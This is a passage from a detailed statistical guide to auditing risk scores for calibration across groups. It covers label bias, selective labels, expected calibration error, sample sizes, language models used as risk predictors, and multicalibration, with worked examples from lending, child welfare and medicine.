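Adding information to a model can also make label bias worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes a future arrest more likely, so a model that uses the neighbourhood gives this person the higher score. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves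 the model's predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of crime less accurate.

When a model's prediction is linear in a variable, leaving that variable out provably improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the variable's correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The auditor can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data, but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the true outcome.

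### Checking a proxy without the true outcome

If the auditor knew the recording rates in the example of groups A and B, dividing by them would give a true risk of 0.30 in both groups (0.27 / 0.9 and 0.18 / 0.6). Without them, the auditor can still calculate a range. If officials record between 50 and 95 percent of events in each group, the true risk is between 0.28 and 0.54 in group A and between 0.19 and 0.36 in group B. The ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell from the records which group has the higher risk.

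Real audits have the same problem. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use two criminal-justice datasets to show that even small biases in the recorded outcome can cast doubt on an audit's conclusions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calculates bounds for many fairness measures and finds that realistic errors in the data can make those bounds too wide to be informative.

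Outside evidence about recording rates can narrow the range. Police reports help only partly, because victims reported about two in five violent incidents in 2019. The reports that Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues used also don't identify offenders, so they can't show how often the same person offends. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the amount of unobserved offending and use that estimate to measure the bias in risk tools.

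*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes a statistical model of how the proxy relates to the true outcome. This model can be used to adjust the predictions. An adjustment that uses protected-group membership may conflict with the legal rule against treating people differently on that basis.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a further check for whether a score is really predicting something else. The auditor chooses an acceptable proxy and an outcome that the score should not be predicting, such as race. The auditor then recalibrates the score separately for each and tests whether its errors are significantly smaller for the acceptable proxy.

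Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and college grades. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. For 91 percent of the students, the model also predicted race better than any of three measures of success. This is weaker evidence than the AUC because 93 percent of the students were white, so a model that gave everyone the same score would get a similar result.

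COMPAS also failed the test, both on whether a person was under 25 and, very narrowly, on race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. Passing would have shown only that the score predicts arrest better than it predicts age or race, not that arrest is a good measure of crime.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

Even officials who record outcomes perfectly may have no outcome to record for some people. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that tests on the available data measure a model's errors only for people whom earlier decision-makers accepted.

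Suppose a hundred applicants have a score of 0.80, and 80 of them would repay. Loan officers interview them all and accept 60, of whom 54 repay. Of the 40 they refuse, 26 would have repaid. The auditor sees only that 90 percent of the borrowers repaid and concludes that the score is too low. If the bank then raises the score to 0.90, drops the interviews and lends to all such applicants, only 80 percent will repay. With a profit of 100 on each repaid loan and a loss of 900 on each default, as in the earlier example, the bank will lose an average of 100 per loan. And if the officers were stricter with one group than another, the auditor might see a difference in calibration that came entirely from the interviews.

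*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, but a refused loan applicant has no repayment record, so the auditor has to define the outcome as what would happen if the bank made the loan.

Medical researchers have long studied the hidden kind as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how it can skew a model that predicts acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors may order a definitive test because of something the recording doesn't show. Recordings with no sign of disease can then appear to indicate a higher risk among tested patients, although they don't among untested patients.

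Without further assumptions, the loan data show only that between 54 and 94 of the hundred applicants would repay, depending on whether none or all of the refused 40 would have done so. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common way to get a single estimate by fitting a model to the accepted applicants and using its predictions for the others. In the example, if the score is the only information on file, this method would give a repayment rate of 90 percent for the refused applicants, when the true figure is 65 percent. The method works only if the data include everything relevant to repayment that influenced the officers' decisions.

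De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when no relevant information about the cases is missing. For example, if officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, the bank has no similar borrowers to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree.

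Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models separately on these patients, using experts' judgments of what would have happened. These judgments are imperfect, and if they reflect the beliefs that guided treatment, they could contain the same mistakes.

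A bank could avoid relying on such judgments by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. This would cost the bank money, and a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

### Outcomes changed by treatment

Sometimes officials observe an outcome for everyone, but their own actions have changed it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A tool predicts whether someone will call about the same child again within six months. Staff want to know how likely another call is if they don't investigate, but the recorded outcomes depend partly on what staff did in the past.

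Suppose there are two groups of a hundred families, and every family has a 50 percent risk of another call without an investigation and a 20 percent risk with one. Staff investigate 80 families in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Further calls, investigated families | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Further calls, other families | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Risk under past decisions | 0.26 | 0.44 |
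| Risk without an investigation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scores of 0.26 and 0.44 would pass an ordinary calibration audit. But staff who relied on them might stop investigating group A, whose risk looks low only because earlier staff investigated so many of its families.

The auditor should instead check calibration under a stated action. If Y⁰ is the outcome when staff don't investigate, the requirement is

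P(Y⁰ = 1 | S = s) = s.

Nobody observes Y⁰ for families that staff investigated, so the auditor has to estimate it from similar families that staff didn't investigate. Checking only those uninvestigated families can mislead, because staff are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse. Coston and colleagues use doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of how staff chose which calls to investigate, and can give the right answer if either model is correct.

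Estimating the risk of another call if a family isn't investigated requires three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of family must have had some chance of being left alone, which the auditor can ensure by excluding cases that staff almost always investigate. And the data must include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk of another call. The auditor can't test this last assumption. If staff respond to fear in a caller's voice and nobody writes it down, families with identical records may have quite different risks.

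The choice of outcome also affects later attempts to make the tool fair. In the experiments, methods that reduced differences between groups in the observed outcomes increased the differences in risk measured under the stated action. An auditor should therefore describe the tool's score as the probability of another call within six months if staff do not investigate, and list what staff may have known that the records leave out.

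## Measuring calibration in each group

Once the outcome is settled, an auditor can check the scores in each group separately by counting how often the outcome happens. The checks usually go from coarse to fine. The auditor compares the average score with the overall rate, fits a line, draws a curve, and then calculates a single number for the size of the error. Most of the difficulty comes from small groups, where chance can look like miscalibration or hide it.

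### Fresh data from the right population

The auditor needs records that the developers did not use to build or correct the model. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its scores fit the people in that data better than they fit anyone else.

The people in the audit should also resemble those the model will score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers deliberately train many medical models on samples in which the condition is more common than among actual patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes one such model, which predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without these events, and its probabilities were far too high.

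If 10 percent of patients have the event, the odds are 1 to 9, but in a balanced sample they are 1 to 1. A model trained on the balanced sample therefore multiplies everyone's odds by about nine. A patient with a true risk of 0.10 gets a score of 0.50, and one with a true risk of 0.25 gets 0.75. An audit on another balanced sample would not detect this error.

Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar cases. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied programs that estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake. Biswas corrected one detector's scores using fakes from six familiar tools, then applied the correction to fakes from 21 tools. The corrected scores were off by an average of 0.03 for tools whose fakes the detector could easily tell from real faces (an AUC above 0.85), but by 0.45 for tools whose fakes it could barely tell from real faces (an AUC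 below 0.60).

A random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If the group makes up 2 percent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 will include about 200 of them. The auditor can sample more people from that group, because this doesn't affect the results for anyone else. But the extra people must be chosen at random from the group, because choosing them by outcome would recreate the problem of the balanced sample.

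### Averages, slopes and curves

The bank from the earlier examples earns 100 on a repaid loan, loses 900 on a default and has a threshold of 0.90. For an audit, it lends to 2,000 applicants from one group, whatever their scores.

| Score | Borrowers | Repaid | Share who repaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 400 | 312 | 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
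| 0.90 | 700 | 610 | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| 0.96 | 400 | 352 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 |

The average score is 0.847, and the repayment rate is also 0.847 (1,694 of the 2,000 borrowers). Medical statisticians express this comparison as the ratio of observed to expected events. Here the ratio is exactly 1. A ratio below 1 would mean the scores were too high on average.

The group passes the check on averages even though its scores are wrong at every level. Its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high, so the errors cancel out. At a score of 0.96, the bank expects to gain 60 on each loan but loses 20.

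The next check would catch this. The auditor converts each score s to log-odds, ln[s / (1 − s)], and fits a line that predicts the log-odds of the outcome:

ln[P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] = a + b × ln[s / (1 − s)].

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. Calibrated scores have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, which often happens when a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. For the bank's borrowers, the slope is only about 0.3.

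Auditors often recalculate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 to measure whether the scores are too high or too low overall. In the balanced-sample example, where every patient's odds were nine times too high, this intercept would be −ln 9, or about −2.2, and the slope, if estimated freely, would be 1.

A straight-line fit can still hide errors confined to part of the score range, such as near the threshold. The auditor therefore draws a calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency against the score. If the scores are calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. When nearly everyone has a different score, the auditor has to group similar scores or fit a smooth curve to the outcomes.

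The curve needs bands to show its uncertainty. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) produce them by bootstrapping in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. They draw a new sample from the people in a group, the same size as the group and allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the result. They do this 200 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

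If the data include several records for each person, the auditor should draw people instead of records. The group comparison in Biswas's deepfake study used 11,190 video frames of only 70 people. Frames of the same face tend to produce similar errors, so treating them as independent would make the bands much too narrow.

### Comparing the groups' curves

An auditor should compare each group's curve with the other groups' curves as well as with the diagonal. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* reports that predictions of hospital stays were slightly better calibrated for African American and Hispanic patients than for white patients. The model overstated everyone's risk, so African American and Hispanic patients probably went to hospital more often than white patients with the same score, and their better calibration was not necessarily an advantage.

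Suppose that among patients with a score of 0.30, 10 percent of white patients and 15 percent of African American patients go to hospital. The error is smaller for African American patients, but a programme that admits everyone above 0.30 would hold them to a stricter standard. Reporting only the size of each group's error would hide this, so the auditor should also report its direction.

A group's curve can also be further from the diagonal than other groups' curves even when its average prediction is right. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, male and female patients, but the average distance between curve and diagonal was 0.015 for Black patients, compared with 0.008 to 0.012 for the others. The study attributes this to the variety of patients in what it describes as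 a large subgroup. A large subgroup would make chance a less likely explanation. A gap of this size would matter only for decisions that depend on differences of a percentage point or two.

Auditors outside a company may not have its scores. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender by training a separate model on the lender's inputs, leaving out race and gender. The model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. This is good evidence that the same inputs indicate a different risk for women than for men, but only indirect evidence about the lender's own scores. The study suggests that regulators could use the same general approach, since interest rates and defaults on individual loans are usually available.

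### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise a calibration curve with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort people into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, ignoring their direction. With n people in total and nₘ people in bin m,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average score in bin m|.

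For the bank's borrowers, the gaps are 0.08, 0.04, 0.029 and 0.08, and the ECE is 0.052. The scores are therefore off by about five percentage points on average.

The observed frequency in a bin usually differs from the true risk by chance. Suppose 200 people with risks near 20 percent and perfectly calibrated scores are sorted into ten bins of 20. The expected number of events in each bin is four, but there will often be two or six. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 0.09, and the average size of a chance gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.07. Since the ECE averages the gaps without regard to direction, they don't cancel out, and the group appears to have an error of about 0.07 when its true error is zero.

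A group of 20,000 has 2,000 people in each bin, and the same calculation gives about 0.007. An auditor who compared the two numbers would conclude that calibration was ten times worse for the smaller group, although the scores are perfectly calibrated for both. Minority groups are often the smaller ones, so this difference will tend to look like evidence of discrimination.

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but lets real errors cancel. If the bank put all 2,000 borrowers in one bin, the ECE would be 0.

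An auditor can estimate how large an ECE chance alone would produce. The auditor assumes that the group's scores are exactly right, generates random outcomes from them, and calculates the ECE, repeating this many times. For the bank's borrowers, the average would be about 0.012. Their actual ECE of 0.052 is far higher, so the scores are miscalibrated.

### Less biased measures

The auditor can also remove the bias from the measure. In each bin, the squared gap between score and observed frequency is too large, on average, by the variance of the observed frequency, so the auditor estimates that variance and subtracts it. Suppose a bin of 20 people has an average score of 0.20 and six of them have the outcome, an observed frequency of 0.30. The squared gap is 0.010, and the estimated variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 19, or about 0.011. The corrected value is slightly below zero, so this bin provides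 no evidence of miscalibration.

Petersen and colleagues average these corrected squares over all the bins and take the square root. They choose the largest number of bins for which the observed frequency still rises with the score, with about the same number of people in each bin and never fewer than ten. In simulations, this measure depended less on sample size than the ECE and the other measures they tried.

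The result is not directly comparable to an ECE, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If everyone's score is off by 0.05, both measures are 0.05. If half the people have correct scores and the other half are off by 0.10, the ECE is still 0.05 but the squared measure is 0.07. The squared measure is useful when a few large errors would do more harm than many small ones.

Even with unlimited data, the ECE can be misleading. Suppose half of a group has the outcome and the model gives everyone 0.500, which is perfectly calibrated. Now raise the score to 0.501 for everyone who has the outcome and lower it to 0.499 for everyone who doesn't. If the two scores fall into separate bins, each is 0.499 away from the outcome rate in its bin, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, although no score has moved by more than 0.001.

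The distance to calibration avoids this jump. It is the smallest average change to people's scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001, since moving every score back to 0.500 would calibrate them. Derhake, Devic and colleagues explain in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that the ECE is never smaller than this distance. A low ECE therefore guarantees that the scores are close to calibrated, but a high ECE doesn't show that they are far from it.

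A short distance means that some calibrated model gives nearly the same scores. Unless many people are very close to the threshold, that model would lead to nearly the same decisions. A high ECE with a short distance may even mean that the scores contain information the user is missing. In the example, anyone who knew what scores of 0.499 and 0.501 meant could predict every outcome.

With several groups, one option is to calculate the distance separately in each group, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and report the largest result. Derhake and colleagues use this weighting because nobody can measure the error in a vanishingly small group. In a fairness audit, though, the weighting can make a small group's large error look minor. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population and has an average error of 0.20 counts for 0.004, while a group that makes up half the population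 and has an error of 0.01 counts for 0.005, so the larger group appears to have the bigger problem. An auditor who wants to know how each group fares should report the unweighted errors, with an interval for each.

### The deepfake detector's vanishing gaps

The details of an estimator can create apparent differences in calibration between groups. In an earlier version of the deepfake study, Biswas reported significant differences by gender, age and skin appearance, but these turned out to come from the way the software handled tied scores.

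Many programs calculate the ECE by sorting people by score and dividing the list into bins with equal numbers of people. If people have the same score, the program may keep them in the order of the data file. Suppose a hundred people all have a score of 0.80, 80 of them have the outcome, and the file lists the other 20 first. With ten people to a bin, nobody in the first two bins has the outcome and everyone in the other eight does. The gaps are 0.80 in two bins and 0.20 in eight, for an ECE of 0.32. Yet the scores are perfectly calibrated, and putting all hundred people in one bin would give an ECE of 0.

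Ties are common after some kinds of recalibration, which give the same score to large blocks of people. Weaker models produce larger blocks. In one of Biswas's tests, the corrected score was effectively 0.838 for every image, and 83.0 percent of the images were fake, so the true error was 0.008. The program reported 0.268.

Biswas fixed the problem by breaking ties at random. The measured error then fell in every group, including from 0.115 to 0.066 for middle-aged people, who had the highest error. The table shows how much higher the error was in the worst group than among everyone together.

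| Characteristic | Excess error in the worst group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.019 |
| Age | 0.045 | −0.018 to 0.062 |
| Ethnicity | 0.030 | −0.096 to 0.053 |
| Skin appearance | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.018 |

Every interval includes zero, so the study no longer provides evidence of a difference. It also doesn't show that the detector is equally reliable for everyone. With only 70 people, an excess error of 0.06 for one age group is still possible. "Skin appearance" here means whether the skin looks shiny, so the study provides no evidence about skin tone.

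### How many people an audit needs

The number of people needed depends on how precisely the auditor wants to know the frequency at a given score. To estimate a rate p to within d either way, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a rate of 20 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 1,540 people, all in the same group and with scores in the same narrow band. If only 5 percent of the group's members have scores in that band, the auditor needs about 31,000 people from the group in total.

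| Rate in the score band | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 140 | 860 | 3,460 |
| 20% or 80% | 250 | 1,540 | 6,150 |
| 50% | 380 | 2,400 | 9,600 |

Comparing two groups takes more data, because both frequencies are uncertain. To estimate the difference between two rates near 20 percent to within 2 points, the auditor needs about 3,070 people from each group in the band.

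Petersen and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether young offenders in Catalonia will reoffend within five years. They set aside about 930 of their 4,652 records for testing and examined 41 overlapping groups of at least a hundred people each. About a third of the young people reoffended, so even the reoffending rate in a group of a hundred is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. The researchers concluded that it was nearly impossible to say anything reliable about the model's fairness.

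Even if all 41 groups were perfectly calibrated, about two of them would fall outside a 95 percent interval by chance.

The same researchers had far more data for a model that predicts depression, with about 160,000 people in the test set and at least 2,000 in each group. With that much data, they found that the scores were clearly better calibrated for some groups than for others. The groups with worse calibration tended to be small.

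Too little data can also affect the decisions themselves. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports an experiment with census income data in which the researchers used progressively smaller samples to work out what each score meant in each group. Decisions based on smaller samples tended to be further from predictive parity.

### Setting a tolerance

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, starting with the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that if there is only one threshold, it is enough for people's true chances to fall on the same side of it as their scores. The bank's scores fail even this weaker test, since borrowers with a score of 0.96 repay only 88 percent of the time. If the threshold may change, the scores need to be accurate across the whole range where it could fall.

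The costs of errors then determine how accurate the scores must be. For the bank, wrongly approving or refusing someone costs 1,000 times the distance between that person's true chance and the threshold. Lending to someone with a chance of 0.88, for example, loses 20 on average. In general, if a mistaken decision may cost at most L, the scores near the threshold can be off by

L / (α + β),

where α is the profit from a repaid loan and β is the loss from a default. If the bank is willing to lose 20 on a mistaken decision, the tolerance is 20 / 1,000, or 0.02.

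This protects the bank but not necessarily the applicants. Refusing an applicant with a 0.91 chance of repaying costs the bank only 10, but the applicant loses the whole loan. The auditor should therefore also count how many people an error would affect. Suppose 10 percent of a group's members have true chances between 0.90 and 0.92. If their scores are 0.02 too low, the bank will wrongly refuse one in ten members of the group. Keeping this below one in fifty would require a tolerance of about 0.004, assuming that people are spread evenly across the range. The auditor would then need over 20,000 people in the score band to measure the error that precisely.

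Once a tolerance is set, the auditor passes a group if the whole 95 percent interval for its error lies within the tolerance and fails it if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more data. With a tolerance of 0.02 and scores near 0.90, a sample of 860 people gives an interval that extends 0.02 in each direction, so the group would pass only if the measured error were almost exactly zero. With 3,460 people, it would pass with a measured error of up to 0.01.

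This rule is stricter than the more common practice of testing whether the error differs significantly from zero. Suppose 200 people in a group have a score of 0.90 but a true chance of only 0.86, so that the bank loses an average of 40 per loan. A standard significance test would miss this error about half the time. An auditor who treated "not significant" as "calibrated" would then pass the group, and would be more likely to pass it if there were less data. Under the interval rule, having less data makes a group less likely to pass, so a company that wants its model to pass has to collect enough data on each group.

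### Skin cancer by sex, age and skin tone

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited a model that estimates the probability that a skin lesion is melanoma. The model had won an international competition in 2020. They tested it on 10,982 images from the competition and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, 95 of which showed melanomas. Both sets included patients' age and sex, but only the smaller one included skin tone.

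The researchers used a test that can find miscalibrated groups without a list of groups to check. It trains additional models to predict where the scores are wrong, then checks those predictions on other data. To find out which characteristics matter, the researchers shuffled each characteristic's values among the patients and measured how much weaker the evidence of miscalibration became.

The model was miscalibrated on both sets of images. On the competition images, the evidence that it overstated some patients' risk was much stronger than the evidence that it understated others' (test statistics of 127 and 8). On the New York images, the evidence was about equally strong in both directions. Apart from the score itself, age was the most important factor in all four tests. Sex mattered less, and skin tone was not a strong factor.

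The study also cites the model's many false positives as a sign that it overstates risk. This is weak evidence, because the researchers counted false positives at the threshold that catches 95 percent of melanomas, and that count depends only on how well the model ranks the lesions.

The finding on skin tone applies only to fairly light skin. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). The New York images included 46 lesions on type I skin, 333 on type II, 202 on type III, 22 on type IV, and none on types V or VI. Only three of the 22 lesions on type IV skin were melanomas, so the true melanoma rate among such lesions could be anywhere from about 5 to 33 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether the scores were right. Dominique and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of darker skin may explain their result.

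They also set the tolerance to zero, so they were testing for perfect calibration. With enough data, every real model would fail such a test. The results show that the errors in the scores depend on age, but not whether those errors are one percentage point or twenty. A clinic would need the calibration curve for each age group to know whether the errors affect who gets a biopsy.

### Language models as risk predictors

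People have started to use language models to estimate a person's risks from a written description. These models need no training on local records, so a hospital or employer can start using one without collecting the outcomes needed to check its probabilities.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on US census data. They described each person in words and asked the model whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They got probabilities both by offering two answers and reading off how likely the model was to choose each, and by asking the model to state a probability as a number.

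With the two-answer question, the language models' ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.63. A conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records had an ECE of 0.00. The test set contained 160,000 people, so small-sample bias can't explain the difference. Most of the language models still ranked people well. Asking for a number usually lowered the ECE of models trained to follow instructions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

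The researchers also compared Black, white and Asian people. The largest difference was in a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. If a landlord used this Mixtral model to screen tenants and an Asian applicant with a true chance of 0.60 got a score of 0.60, a Black applicant with the same chance would get about 0.43. Most of the other models had smaller differences, and a few gave Black people scores that were too high compared with other groups, so an auditor can learn little about one language model by testing another.

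Later studies have found similar errors in other settings. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model on 31 datasets. The models' scores were often too high or too low across the whole range, even when the ranking was good.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a language model adapted to hospital notes. The model used records of a patient's first 24 hours in hospital to estimate the chance that the patient would die there. It ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.926, slightly higher than that of a conventional model trained on local data. But its average estimate was 31.2 percent, while only 2.6 percent of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, equal to the difference between those two figures, so the model overstated the risk at practically every level.

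A correction with two adjustable numbers reduced the ECE to 0.007. When fitted to only 50 local patients, it gave an ECE of about 0.03, which is larger than the death rate, so the tolerance for a rare outcome has to be much tighter than for a common one. These figures are for all patients together. Among 200 patients, about five would die. If a minority group made up a tenth of the 200, the hospital would probably see no deaths in that group and couldn't tell whether the correction worked there.

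*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes calibration by subgroup as a prerequisite for clinical use, but its test data didn't include patients' demographic characteristics, so calibration by subgroup couldn't be measured.

There is some reason to expect differences between groups. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tested a Llama model by giving it only a person's race, ethnicity or gender and asking about medical risk. The model sometimes rated Black, Hispanic and Asian people as higher-risk than white people. It said in some answers that women were at lower risk and in others that men were. The researchers didn't compare the answers with outcomes, so the results don't measure calibration. But they suggest that a group's scores could shift with the wording of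 the question, as GPT-4o mini's did on the census data. An auditor should therefore treat the exact wording as part of the model and repeat the audit whenever the wording changes.

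## Choosing which groups to check

An auditor also has to decide which groups to check. Hu objects to the common claim that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of each group, pointing out that everyone belongs to many groups.

In Hu's example, a score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80 percent chance of the outcome. The people with this score fall into eight groups of equal size.

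| Share with the outcome, among people who score 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All four groups | 92.5% | 67.5% |

An auditor who checked race would find that an 8 means a risk of 80 percent for both Black and white people. Checking age, or every combination of race and age, gives the same result, since each row averages 80 percent. But an 8 means 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. A court that read an 8 as 80 percent and detained everyone with a risk above 75 percent would detain all the women with an 8, although three of the four groups of women are below that threshold.

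Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 percent if we go by her race or her age, 67.5 percent if we go by her sex, and 70 percent if we use all three. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Hu objects that people who say calibrated scores "mean the same thing" have assumed an answer without arguing for it. If race were the right group for everyone, learning Emily's sex, or that she has a disability, should never change anyone's estimate of her risk. Anyone who had a general method for finding the right group could look up that group's frequency directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

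### Why a model can't be calibrated for every group

Suppose a hundred people have a score of 0.80 and 80 of them have the outcome. The other 20 are also a group, with a score of 0.80 and an outcome rate of zero. Every model that makes errors has a group like this, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group.

But nobody could have picked out those 20 people in advance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20 percent in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. The complaint is unreasonable because nobody could tell beforehand which days would be sunny.

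It is more reasonable to consider only groups that an auditor can identify from the records before the outcome occurs. A model could be calibrated in all of these groups without predicting every outcome if it gave each combination of recorded characteristics the true frequency of the outcome for that combination. Statisticians call this strong calibration. It is still unachievable in practice because twenty yes-or-no characteristics have over a million combinations, and most of them will appear in the data once or not at all.

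### Protected groups and their intersections

Auditors usually start with characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race and sex, and then combine them. The combinations matter because errors for smaller groups can cancel out when those groups are merged. For example, a score of 0.80 might correspond to an actual rate of 0.90 for Black men and white women but 0.70 for Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the score matches the average rate for each race and each sex, even though it is wrong for all four groups. Hu also cites intersectionality theory's point that analyses of a group's typical member tend to neglect its most marginalised members.

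The required sample grows quickly as groups are combined. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make forty combinations. As worked out earlier, estimating a rate near 80 percent with a margin of two points takes about 1,540 people per group, so the auditor would need about 62,000 people in that score band alone.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva, whose argument Hu discusses, thinks it is too demanding to require any statistical criterion to hold for all groups. He would require it only for groups with social or historical significance. In his example, a model scores drivers' risk using only their credit. Older drivers are safer than younger drivers with the same score if their credit is good, but riskier if it is bad. Eva considers the model fair to older drivers because the errors offset each other. Hu replies that an older driver with good credit still gets too high a risk score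 relative to younger drivers, and doesn't benefit when an older driver with bad credit gets one that is too low.

Hu's reply is a good reason to check narrower groups as well as broad ones. The most socially significant groups can still get the largest samples and the tightest tolerances.

### Multicalibration

An auditor can't simply correct the scores for each group separately, because the groups overlap. In Hu's table, a white woman's score needs no correction if we look at white people but should fall to 0.675 if we look at women. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives this overlap and the number of groups as the reasons group-by-group recalibration fails.

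Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a solution. The auditor chooses a large collection of groups, such as every group that a combination of four characteristics can define, and a tolerance α. For every group g in the collection and every score s, the model must satisfy

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α.

The definition exempts a small share of each group's members, since some scores will be too rare in a group to check. It also requires each group to be above a minimum size.

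The correction algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort each group's members into narrow score bands, and compare the average score in each band with the frequency of the outcome.
2. Find a group and band where the gap exceeds the tolerance.
3. Shift the scores of everyone in that group and band by the gap, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat with the new scores until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

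Here is how it changes the women's scores in Hu's table if the collection contains only the two races, two ages and two sexes, and the tolerance is 0.02. Everyone's score starts at 0.80.

| | True rate | After correcting by sex | Then by race | Then by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, 35 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Black women, 20 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| White women, 35 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
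| White women, 20 (Emily) | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Once the algorithm has separated women from men, the Black people with a score of 0.675 are all women. Checking race at that score therefore means checking an intersection of race and gender, even though the list includes no intersections.

With a slightly looser tolerance of 0.03, the algorithm would have stopped after the correction by sex, because every remaining gap in the groups it checks is 0.025 or less. Black women aged 35 would then have a score of 0.675 and a true rate of 0.80, and the model would still count as multicalibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes more generally that multicalibration can allow substantial coarsening, in which people with quite different risks share a score. Adding the intersections to the collection of groups would catch the gap for Black women aged 35.

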